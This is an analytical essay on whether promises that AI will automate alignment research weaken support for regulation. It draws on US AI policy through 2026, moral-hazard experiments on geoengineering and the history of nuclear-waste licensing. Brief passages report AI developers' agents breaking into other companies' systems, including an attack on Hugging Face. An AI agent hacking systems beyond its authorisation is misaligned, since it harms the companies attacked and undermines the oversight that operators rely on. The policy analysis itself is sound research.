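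Competition with China explains more of regulators' and legislators' positions than the promise that AI will solve alignment does. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan said that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). At the June 2025 hearing, when Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws, Representative Darin LaHood asked whether such laws would stop America from winning. Members who worried about slowing American developers also wanted strict controls on chips sold to China and a ban on Chinese models in federal agencies. Fear of losing a race explains both positions, while confidence that AI will solve alignment would explain only the preference for light rules at home.

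Concern for economic growth also favors lighter rules, and it is hard to separate from concern about competition because officials usually mention the two together. Clark told the hearing that safety and growth need not conflict, comparing AI to cars, which people buy partly because they have seat belts and airbags. Representative Dusty Johnson said he wanted to believe this but pointed out that resources were scarce. If safety does slow companies down, members who care most about growth have a reason to prefer lighter rules even if they take the danger seriously.

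Lobbying probably mattered too. In May 2025 Altman and the heads of three other technology companies urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift for Altman and some of the others. PPC Land quotes a consultant who attributes the delay in signing the 2026 order to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. That is one outsider's account, but the shorter review looks like what an industry would ask for.

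Some officials and advisers also distrust regulation on principle. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. By then the best-known version of the promise had weakened, because OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, describes a related outlook in an essay on his own views, Dean, in *2023*. He thinks technology has done people overwhelmingly more good than harm, and that many in AI safety are far too vague about what a superintelligence could do. Neither belief depends on AI solving alignment. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could do almost anything might even be less inclined to count on it to solve alignment.

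These explanations don't rule out the promise as an influence. A lobbyist could use it in a private meeting, and a legislator who thought alignment was hopeless might see less point in winning the race. Mark Beall, another witness at the June hearing, made a distinction that would help such a legislator. He separated the commercial race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". People who treat these as one race can support acceleration without asking whether anyone will be able to control the result. Researchers would need lobbying records, officials' private notes or experiments with the officials themselves to find out whether the promise encourages this.

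### Laws, bills and an official warning

State legislatures have kept writing binding rules while developers described their plans to automate alignment. The law firm Crowell & Moring's review, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a wave of state laws on transparency plans and reporting serious incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits, and new laws in California create a process for validating AI auditors. Legislators content to leave safety to future AI would have had little reason to require human auditors now. They might have passed even stricter laws without the promise, but nothing in the firm's account suggests that they held back because of it.

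Congress has moved more slowly, though members of both parties want compulsory rules. The FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026 with Democratic support, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Obernolte said regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He also wanted to avoid state laws that differ from one another, so the bill could replace some stricter state rules.

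Two bills from September would go much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The bills would then ban superintelligence and restrict systems that could help create it. An automated AI researcher would probably fall under that restriction, so the bills could outlaw the tool that developers want to use for alignment. Both remained in committee, so they are evidence only of what some legislators believe.

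Incidents have prompted more of this activity than promises have. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, House members wrote to the company demanding hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked for logs of the attack, whereas the senators in 2024 had asked about a pledge.

At least one government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, has studied the promise closely and is worried about it. The institute published the 2026 paper on how automated alignment could lead a developer to a mistaken safety assessment. The paper isn't government policy, but it shows that some experts inside a government treat the plan as a risk to investigate.

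Federal law may stay weak even if most legislators are alarmed. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If Trump vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, overriding him would still take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

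### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

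Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

None of these relies on future AI to solve alignment. The companies promised to supervise the models they have now. The accord followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

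Voluntary promises can still delay regulation, whatever their content. The signatories left legislation for later, writing that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology, although nobody had yet audited anything under them.

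How much protection the accord provides depends on details the signatories left open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

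The administration followed up in October, when Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. In November the Justice Department announced a task force whose duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The government was still committed to light regulation, but it had begun asking the companies for dates.

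US officials met the signatories of the AI accord on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they would put their internal controls in place, all by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they committed to have minimum standards for those controls and said they would aim to have a board committee review compliance. Congress will be able to check within weeks whether the companies have hired auditors, which is far easier than checking whether AI will one day solve alignment.

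## Experiments on whether a promised fix weakens support for precaution

To test whether a promised fix weakens support for precaution, researchers can tell one randomly chosen group about a future fix, tell another group nothing about it, and see which group wants more precaution. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be alike in other ways on average. Researchers can't make this comparison with legislative records, which don't show what officials would have done if nobody had promised that AI would solve alignment.

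Nobody appears to have tested experimentally whether the promise of automated alignment weakens support for precaution. The closest experiments are about climate change. For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether people care less about cutting emissions after learning about proposals to reflect sunlight away from the Earth or remove carbon dioxide from the air. Most of these experiments find little or no weakening on average, but their details give several reasons not to assume the same about AI.

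### Balanced and exaggerated messages

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues surveyed 2,509 Americans online in April 2024 for *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025). Everyone first read a short explanation of global warming. Some people then read a text on the risks and benefits of spraying particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, some read a text saying that cutting emissions is essential, some read both texts, and the rest read neither.

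Participants then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel-efficiency standards. Those who had read both texts supported the policies 0.053 standard deviations more than those who had read neither. That difference would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile, and it could easily be chance. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of 0.01 standard deviations to a rise of 0.12, so a large fall in support is very unlikely.

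People who read the text about reflecting sunlight did become 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts. They also became 0.20 standard deviations more worried that delay would force people to use unproven and harmful technologies. Researchers call this a "clarion call" effect, because a drastic remedy can make the problem seem more serious.

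An exaggerated description can have the opposite effect. Antoan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and others, in which some Americans read that with this technology "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. Their support for cutting emissions fell, while a more moderate text had no such effect. (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo summarise the same experiment differently, writing that support fell whatever the wording, though by varying amounts.)

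OpenAI's 2023 announcement contained something like both messages. Its four-year timetable was close to the exaggerated message, while OpenAI's admission that it had no solution yet was closer to the balanced one.

The effect may also depend on the kind of fix. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and others reported that learning about carbon removal could reduce support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, a 2022 experiment by some of the same researchers controlled for the effect of reading about climate change and found no weakening of support. Carbon removal probably sounds less alarming than putting sulphur in the stratosphere, so it is less likely to frighten people into caution. Automated alignment could sound like either, because some people will picture a diligent assistant that finds bugs and others will picture one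 AI secretly shaping the next.

### Real money and a hidden purpose

Supporting a carbon tax in a survey costs nothing, so some researchers have studied how people spend money. Christine Merk and others published an early experiment of this kind in 2016, with about 650 people in Germany. Those who read about reflecting sunlight were willing to pay more for carbon offsets, which fund emissions cuts elsewhere.

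Antoan and colleagues point out a weakness in its main analysis, which adjusted for answers people gave after reading the text. If the text makes people more worried, for example, comparing only equally worried people removes part of the text's effect. The adjustment can also mean that the groups being compared contain different kinds of people, which random assignment should prevent.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also adjusted for some answers given after reading the texts, such as whether people believed in human-caused climate change, but the results were the same without this adjustment. They hid what they were studying. In March 2022, they recruited 2,500 Americans for a study of "current topics" and kept the 2,284 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Everyone read texts about abortion and gene editing, and a third text about racism, reflecting sunlight or cutting emissions,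 depending on their group. Participants could earn up to 30 pence in a quiz and give it to one of three charities, including one that worked on climate change. They could also click on links to real petitions.

| Outcome | Read about reflecting sunlight (910 people) | Read about cutting emissions (678) | Read about racism (696) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
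| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

The text about reflecting sunlight had no significant effect compared with the one about racism. Because the experiment could have been too small to detect an effect, the researchers also tested how large an effect they could rule out. They excluded a change of 5 percentage points or more in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. But only about 15 percent gave, so a 5-point change would equal a third of the donors. The 95 percent range for donations runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, and a 3-point fall would still be a loss of nearly a fifth of the donors.

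In the last row of the table, people who read about reflecting sunlight were less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who read about cutting emissions, by 0.20 points. By a rough calculation from the published averages, that gap is nearly three times its standard error. However, the planned tests compared each text with the one about racism. This comparison was not planned, and with several outcomes to choose from, the gap could still be due to chance. If the effect is real, the promised fix may do harm mainly by replacing a message about precaution. Even if a newspaper story on automated alignment reassures nobody, running it instead of a story on safety testing could leave readers less cautious than they would otherwise have been.

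### Facebook advertisements

*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) reports the largest test, three experiments that showed advertisements for an American environmental charity to about 340,000 Facebook users in all. In the first, about 172,000 people saw advertisements asking them to "like" the charity's page. Presenting sunlight reflection as part of a "sensible" or "rational" climate policy made no significant difference compared with similar advertisements about clean technology.

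The only clear difference came from the most extreme wording, among people already interested in the environment. An advertisement calling solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse" drew 0.61 percentage points more likes from conservatives than one attacking Big Oil without mentioning the technology, and 0.74 points fewer from liberals.

In the second experiment, about 91,000 people interested in the environment saw an invitation to sign up for the charity's newsletter. The table shows the share who signed up.

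| What the advertisement was about | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Carbon removal, which can't replace emissions cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal, which can replace them | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Reflecting sunlight, which can't replace emissions cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Reflecting sunlight, which can replace them | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

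Among liberals, every message that mentioned one of the technologies drew at least a third fewer sign-ups than the message about emissions. These drops are statistically significant, but readers could easily miss them because the paper's summary reports little or no effect overall.

The drops in sign-ups don't necessarily mean that people cared less about emissions. The advertisements that presented a technology as a replacement asked people to support work on that technology, and some environmentalists may have disliked the technology. But the other advertisements asked for help with reducing emissions and told readers not to let the technology distract them, and sign-ups among liberals still fell by more than half when the technology was reflecting sunlight. Perhaps the longer message lost people's attention, or the mention of a distraction distracted them.

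A third experiment used almost the same wording with about 82,000 people but asked for likes instead of sign-ups, and most of the declines disappeared. Among moderates, the message that reflecting sunlight couldn't replace emissions cuts increased the share who clicked "like" from 2.55 to 3.56 percent. Unlike signing up for a newsletter, liking a page is public and takes only one click. A promise could therefore leave people's public support unchanged while making them less willing to do anything that takes time.

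Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, asked 2,123 American voters about different messages on reflecting sunlight. Support for the technology depended decisively on whether the source shared the voter's party, and less on how the message presented it. The researchers measured support for the technology itself, not for cutting emissions. But a promise about AI might similarly reassure people who trust the company making the promise and alarm people who don't.

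Some of these researchers have an interest in the answer, because a finding of moral hazard would be an argument against studying geoengineering. Wagner co-directed the Harvard solar geoengineering programme that helped fund the Facebook experiments. Antoan and colleagues received $5,000 for their survey from a climate-engineering initiative at the University of Chicago. They registered their analysis in advance and planned to publish their data, so other researchers can check the result.

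### Expecting others to slacken

Someone answering a survey alone doesn't have to consider what other people might do with the fix. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) tested how people behave when they do, using a game that 120 students played for real money in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, every student received 100 tokens and decided how many to spend on protecting the group from a disaster.

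In half the sessions, from the sixth round onwards, students could also use a free but imperfect fix after seeing how much protection their group had bought. The highest dose of the fix chosen by any member applied to all three, and both too much and too little were costly. In the first five rounds, before anyone had the fix, both sets of students spent an average of about 48 tokens on protection. Over the next ten rounds, they spent an average of 41 when the fix was available and 33 when it wasn't.

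Cherry and colleagues suggest that students bought more protection to reduce the need for a fix that someone else might overuse. That fear was reasonable, since the average dose of the fix was 25 percent above the best level for the group. The 1,800 individual decisions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions would be, because there were only eight sessions and students in the same session kept playing with one another. If the explanation is right, a government might respond to the promise of automated alignment with more precaution if it feared a rival's hasty use of it, but would not have this reason to do so if it considered the fix harmless.

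Policymakers may also wrongly expect others to slacken. Talbot Andrews and others tested this in another climate game, published in 2022. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's summary, players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. Antoan and colleagues report that this expectation discouraged the policymakers from using the technology. An official could similarly refuse to fund useful research on automated alignment for fear that companies would relax. That fear might be more justified for AI companies than for the citizens in the game, because the companies would bear only a small part of the damage.

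People seem more likely to expect a promised fix to weaken other people's efforts than their own. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, gave 610 British adults a fact sheet about geoengineering that ended with a quotation from an invented scientist. In one version he warned that the technology would distract from cutting emissions. In another he welcomed the chance to keep driving and flying, and in a third he said something neutral. Participants found the warning the most convincing. Those who read it were also more likely to think that other people would do less about climate change, but no more likely to say that they would do less themselves.

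All the participants had read about geoengineering, so the experiment doesn't test whether learning about it weakens support for emissions cuts. People who doubted climate change, or who put a high value on wealth and power, were more likely to say that the technology made them less inclined to change their own behaviour. An average effect near zero could hide a larger effect on a few people, which would matter a great deal if those people ran companies.

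Researchers disagree about what earlier experiments found. Cherry and colleagues list a 2016 British survey by Fairbrother among studies that tend to find an increase in efforts to cut emissions, whereas Antoan and colleagues report that the survey found no significant effect. Averaging all the experiments would not settle whether a promised fix weakens support for precaution, because they measure different things, such as tokens in a game, clicks on Facebook and opinions about a carbon tax.

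### Voluntary programmes and demand for laws

Companies can also reduce the demand for regulation by appearing to deal with a problem themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people whether they supported strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary programme and asked again.

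The programmes varied in how much they required, for example packaging with 30 or 70 percent recycled content, and in whether half or all of the companies took part. Even modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict laws. Asking the same people twice may have exaggerated the change, since participants could guess that the programme was supposed to affect their answer.

Malhotra (2019) reports simulations based on the results, in which supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing. The figure fell to 4 percent when the whole industry joined a strong programme and to 16 percent when it joined a weak one. Companies could therefore avoid most of the pressure for laws with a weak programme, as long as they all joined. The 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues found the effect only when nearly all companies joined, while the published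 abstract says the effect was strongest when all of them did.

One developer's plan to automate alignment resembles a programme with few members, so it should do little to reduce the demand for laws. The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to a broad but modest programme, because six of the largest American AI companies signed it. These results suggest that the accord would delay legislation more than any single company's promise would. However, participants in the experiment considered recycled plastic, which an inspector can measure, and people may be less satisfied by commitments that are harder to check.

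*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that voluntary corporate action could increase support for laws, although the paper started from the worry that such action crowds them out. One plausible reason is that a company that follows a rule voluntarily shows that the rule is affordable. If one developer paid for independent audits and still made money, legislators might find it easier to require them of everyone. A promise that AI will solve alignment later provides no such evidence about what precautions cost today.

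### Public opinion and the people who decide

Most of these experiments measure the opinions of ordinary people, who may have little influence on the decision. Olaf Corry objected in an online discussion that Antoan and colleagues' survey doesn't justify their conclusion that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research. He argued that elites would probably decide whether to reflect sunlight, and that the research could weaken emissions cuts through politics, markets or ideology without changing public opinion. He added that most Americans already favour faster cuts but don't get them.

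Douglas MacMartin, who studies geoengineering, agreed in the same discussion that opinion surveys don't necessarily predict policy. But he doubted that people would see the technology as a reason to stop cutting emissions, any more than drivers run red lights because they have airbags.

Corry's objection applies even more strongly to AI, because a few executives decide how much computing power goes to safety research and voters never see most of those decisions. Experts may also react differently from the public. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey in which laypeople showed moral hazard over geoengineering but experts did not. That is mildly encouraging, but those experts didn't own shares in companies that would profit from the technology.

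### The nearest evidence on AI

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported in 2026 that support for a ban on data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when people were offered safeguards instead. This suggests that about a third of the ban's supporters would accept milder measures, which fits the experiments on voluntary programmes.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of promising automated alignment. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including noise and electricity prices. Safeguards are also precautions, so someone who prefers them to a ban may want just as much protection, whereas automated alignment offers none until the technology works. And since the institute campaigns on AI policy, other researchers should replicate the result with their own wording before anyone relies on it.

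### An experiment on the promise itself

An experiment on automated alignment could use the best features of the climate studies. Most people know little about alignment, so a text about solving it may be the first they hear of the problem, and could alarm them for that reason alone. All participants should therefore first read the same short explanation of the risk. Each would then read one of five texts of similar length.

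| Text | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | Nothing more about AI |
| Present precautions | Companies can test models and let outsiders audit them |
| Balanced plan | Developers hope to have AI do much of the research, with early results and known limits |
| Exaggerated promise | AI will solve alignment within four years |
| Plan with conditions | The balanced plan, plus the work people must finish before they can trust it |

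Comparing the balanced plan with the unrelated topic would show whether learning about automated alignment reassures people. Comparing it with the text on precautions would test whether the plan does harm by replacing that message, as the intentions participants reported in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment weakly suggest. The text with conditions would test whether people want more precaution once they understand that the plan depends on it. Researchers could take the exaggerated promise from real headlines to avoid inventing claims, then tell participants afterwards what the developers had actually said.

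The main outcome would be support for a set of precautions, such as compulsory testing, independent audits and liability for accidents. Participants should also be able to give part of their payment to a charity working on AI safety, because stating support costs them no money. Researchers would ask how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, to see whether any change in support comes from a change in that belief. They should repeat the questions two weeks later, since the effect of one short text may fade quickly.

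The sample would have to be large. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 2,100 people in each group.

Measuring an effect on donations requires more participants. If 15 percent of people normally give, detecting a fall to 12 percent takes about 2,700 people per group, or roughly 13,600 across all five groups. The researchers should recruit about 15,000 to allow for people who fail the attention checks. That is six times as many as Antoan and colleagues surveyed, though far fewer than the number who saw the Facebook advertisements.

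Officials and company managers are harder to recruit. With 400 officials split between the balanced plan and the unrelated topic, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations or more. They would miss a smaller effect that might still decide a close vote.

Even a large survey couldn't establish whether people who wanted less precaution were wrong, because nobody knows the chance that AI will solve alignment. A game could, because the researchers would set the odds. Suppose each player stands to lose $8 in a disaster. A $2 precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 percent, and a later fix might avert the disaster anyway. With a fix that works a quarter of the time, the precaution saves a player who bears the whole loss

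0.4 × $8 × 0.75 = $2.40,

so it is worth buying. The researchers could then change one thing at a time.

| Version of the game | True chance that the fix works | What the player hears | Share of the loss the player bears | What the precaution saves the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest odds | 25% | The true chance | All | $2.40 |
| Sales pitch | 25% | It will very probably work | All | $2.40 |
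| Shared loss | 25% | The true chance | Half | $1.20 |
| Better fix | 50% | The true chance | All | $1.60 |

If fewer players bought the precaution after the sales pitch than after hearing the honest odds, the pitch would have falsely reassured them. If fewer bought it in the shared-loss version, that would be moral hazard, and if fewer bought it when the fix was better, that would be rational reliance. The pitch could come from another player who earns a bonus whenever someone skips the precaution, and the researchers could reveal that bonus to half the players to see whether disclosure helps. Managers at AI companies could also play, to test whether people who know the technology are better at resisting a sales pitch.

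## Nuclear power built before its waste problem was solved

The record of promises about nuclear waste covers nearly seventy years, while experiments follow people for a few weeks at most. American utilities built reactors before anyone had a permanent place for the waste, because officials expected one to exist by the time the utilities needed it. The United States still doesn't have one. In October 2026, Finland became the first country to license a permanent repository for used reactor fuel.

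Utilities remove fuel from a reactor after four to six years, when it no longer produces energy efficiently. Someone standing close to this spent fuel would receive a fatal dose of radiation within minutes, and the fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Utilities cool it in deep pools of water and can later move it into steel and concrete casks.

### Salt in Kansas

In 1957 the National Academy of Sciences' *Report on Disposal of Radioactive Waste on Land*, written by a committee of geologists and geophysicists, recommended burying the most radioactive waste in salt. Salt deposits are dry, and salt flows slowly under pressure, so cracks in it tend to close. The committee thought many American sites could be safe, but warned that scientists had not yet done most of the research needed to establish this.

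The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tested the idea in a disused salt mine under Lyons, a Kansas town of about 4,500 people. *An “Atomic Garbage Dump” for Kansas* (Walker, 2006) describes how, from 1965 to 1968, scientists lowered highly radioactive fuel into the floor of the mine and measured how the salt responded to heat and radiation. In early 1970 they reported that they had resolved most of the major technical problems.

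By then the AEC was in a hurry, because it had promised an Idaho senator that it would move waste out of his state and the nuclear industry was growing quickly. In June 1970 the agency named Lyons the tentative site for a repository, and an official later estimated that the site could open in 1975 if the remaining studies went well.

The tests had shown how salt behaves, but not whether Lyons was a good place for a repository. William Hambleton, director of the Kansas Geological Survey, wanted more research on groundwater, heat flow and old oil and gas wells. The AEC's staff recognised that further studies could "seriously challenge" the site, but recommended acquiring it anyway. The agency announced its choice while Hambleton and other scientists were meeting in another city to review it.

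In 1971 the president of a neighbouring salt company provided the decisive evidence when he warned that his mine could carry water into the repository. His company had also pumped about 170,000 gallons of water into a well near Lyons in 1965, and the water had disappeared. Hambleton compared the site to Swiss cheese. By early 1972 the AEC had nearly abandoned Lyons, and it soon turned to storing waste above ground.

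The promise of a repository became a requirement, as in the earlier cycle of promise and requirement. This led the AEC to rush and dismiss awkward questions rather than relax. Outsiders found the flaw before any waste arrived for permanent burial, so the mistake did not contaminate Kansas's water, though the AEC lost the site and its reputation in the state.

### Confidence as a basis for licensing

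Without a repository, power stations began to run out of space for spent fuel. Their designers had expected utilities to ship it away soon after it cooled. The pool at Vermont Yankee held 600 bundles of fuel, and without more space the plant would have had to close in August 1978. Its owner asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, for permission to pack in 2,000. The Prairie Island plant in Minnesota made a similar request.

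Opponents objected that the two plants could become permanent waste sites. An NRC appeal board replied that it could presume a repository would be ready in time, because the commission had expressed confidence in one. In 1977 the commission had written that it would not continue to license reactors without reasonable confidence that the waste "can and will in due course be disposed of safely". But it wrote this while refusing a request to investigate the question, and the appeal board then used the statement as a reason not to investigate it for the two plants.

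In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, found that the commission had not based its assurances on a formal inquiry into disposal. It told the commission to consider whether there would be somewhere else to put the fuel by 2007 to 2009, when the plants' licences expired, and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants. But the court let the permission to expand the pools stand, because cancelling it would in effect have closed the plants. An environmental group asked for a halt to all licensing in the meantime, but the NRC (1979) refused.

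The commission gave its answer, which became known as the "waste confidence" decision, in the NRC's *Rulemaking on the Storage and Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1984). It found "reasonable assurance" of five things:

1. Safe disposal deep underground was technically feasible.
2. At least one repository would be available by 2007 to 2009.
3. Utilities would manage the waste safely until then.
4. They could store fuel safely for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expired.
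5. More storage would be available if they needed it.

These findings applied to every reactor, so someone opposing a particular plant could not contest them when it applied for a licence.

The commission's forecast gave the same years as the court's question. This doesn't prove that the commission chose those years to reach the answer it needed. According to the GAO's *DOE Does Not Plan To Use an Abandoned Salt Mine at Lyons* (1982), the Department of Energy was then aiming to open a repository by the end of the century, so the forecast allowed for several years' delay. But the commission had a strong reason to remain confident, because its own 1977 policy would have required it to stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence in disposal.

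### A date that kept moving

| Year of forecast | Who made it | When the first repository would open | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | AEC, for Lyons | 1975 | 5 |
| 1982 | Department of Energy | By the end of the century | About 18 |
| 1984 | NRC | 2007 to 2009 | 23 to 25 |
| 1990 | NRC | By 2025 | Up to 35 |
| 2010 | NRC | "When necessary" | No date |

Between 1970 and 1990, the repository's expected opening moved back by up to 50 years, or about two and a half years for every year that passed. The NRC dropped its 2007 to 2009 date at least 17 years ahead and its 2025 date 15 years ahead, so it never had to admit that a deadline still in force had passed.

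The NRC acknowledged that its 1984 decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years until a repository was available. Revising a forecast early can be a sign of honesty, but the NRC hadn't said what it would do if the repository's expected date slipped. Each time it slipped, the NRC changed the forecast and licensing continued.

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, utilities paid the US government a fee, and the government agreed to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. It missed the deadline, and courts made it compensate the utilities for storage costs. By the early 2020s it had paid roughly $10 billion, and the country had more than 80,000 tonnes of spent fuel from its power stations. The penalty didn't produce a repository, because it fell on taxpayers and not on the officials and legislators who could have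 provided one. The compensation also partly insured the utilities against delay, which is close to moral hazard in the original sense.

By 2002 the government was considering only one site for a repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Congress approved it that year over the state's objections. In 2005 Nevada asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reopen its waste confidence findings. The commission refused in *State of Nevada; Denial of a Petition for Rulemaking* (2005), and insisted that its forecast of a repository by 2025 did not jeopardise a fair decision on Yucca Mountain. Even so, rejecting the only site under consideration would have made that forecast very hard to meet.

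The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. Opponents raised 318 objections, and the NRC's licensing boards agreed to consider all but 17. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application.

The NRC also expected many applications for new reactors, and wanted to update its findings so that it could process the applications efficiently. Its *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) assumed that the Yucca Mountain repository would not be built and replaced the date of 2025 with "when necessary". It also extended the period for which the NRC considered storage at the plants safe, from 30 years after a reactor's licensed life to 60. Leaving out the date was more realistic, given the politics, but outsiders could no longer check whether the forecast had failed.

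### Planning for no repository

Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged the update, and in 2012 the same appeals court struck it down. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, published on FindLaw, the judges wrote that the commission had never examined the environmental effects of failing to build a repository and apparently had "no longterm plan other than hoping" for one.

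The judges objected that even a justified "reasonable assurance" leaves a chance of failure, and that the law required the commission to consider both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. If the commission was 90 percent confident that there would be a repository, for example, and having none would do $100 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion. The commission could have skipped studying the consequences only if the chance of failure was remote. The judges didn't decide whether its optimism was justified.

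The commission had argued that such a study would be an "abstract exercise". After losing, it stopped all licensing activities that relied on the findings, according to the NRC's *Waste Confidence*, and set up a new directorate to deal with the problem. About two years later it adopted a rule on continued storage, supported by a study that included the possibility that no repository would ever open. The assumptions include that someone will replace the dry casks every 100 years and that institutions will look after the fuel permanently, according to Midpage's summary of a later case.

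Several states, environmental groups and Native American communities challenged that rule too and lost (ELR, *New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2016). The D.C. Circuit (2016) noted in its ruling that the country still "lacks a permanent solution" for spent fuel.

The commission could have studied what would happen without a repository much earlier, but this seemed unnecessary because it was confident there would be one. After the study, it resumed licensing reactors. This weakens the claim that the promise of a repository made the growth of nuclear power possible, because the commission might have licensed the same plants in the 1980s on the basis of temporary storage alone.

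The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the Obama administration, argues in *Obama Administration* that the link between waste and licensing was almost irrelevant for 30 years because no utility wanted to build a new plant. That is a fair point about new orders, but the NRC also relied on its findings to license reactors already under construction and to extend the licences of old ones. The clearest effect of the promise was that opponents of those licences couldn't argue about what would happen if it failed.

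### Making expansion conditional

Some governments tried to settle the waste question before allowing more reactors. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of their waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state could protect itself from the economic risks of unsolved disposal. The ban limited how much waste California would produce, but the state couldn't create a repository because that was a federal responsibility. The ban may not have stopped many reactors, since utilities across the country had lost interest in ordering them.

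A British royal commission chaired by the physicist Brian Flowers gave similar advice the same year, recommending against a large nuclear programme until someone had shown beyond reasonable doubt that long-lived waste could be contained safely. The recommendation wasn't binding, and later governments approved more reactors. Britain still hasn't chosen a site for a waste repository.

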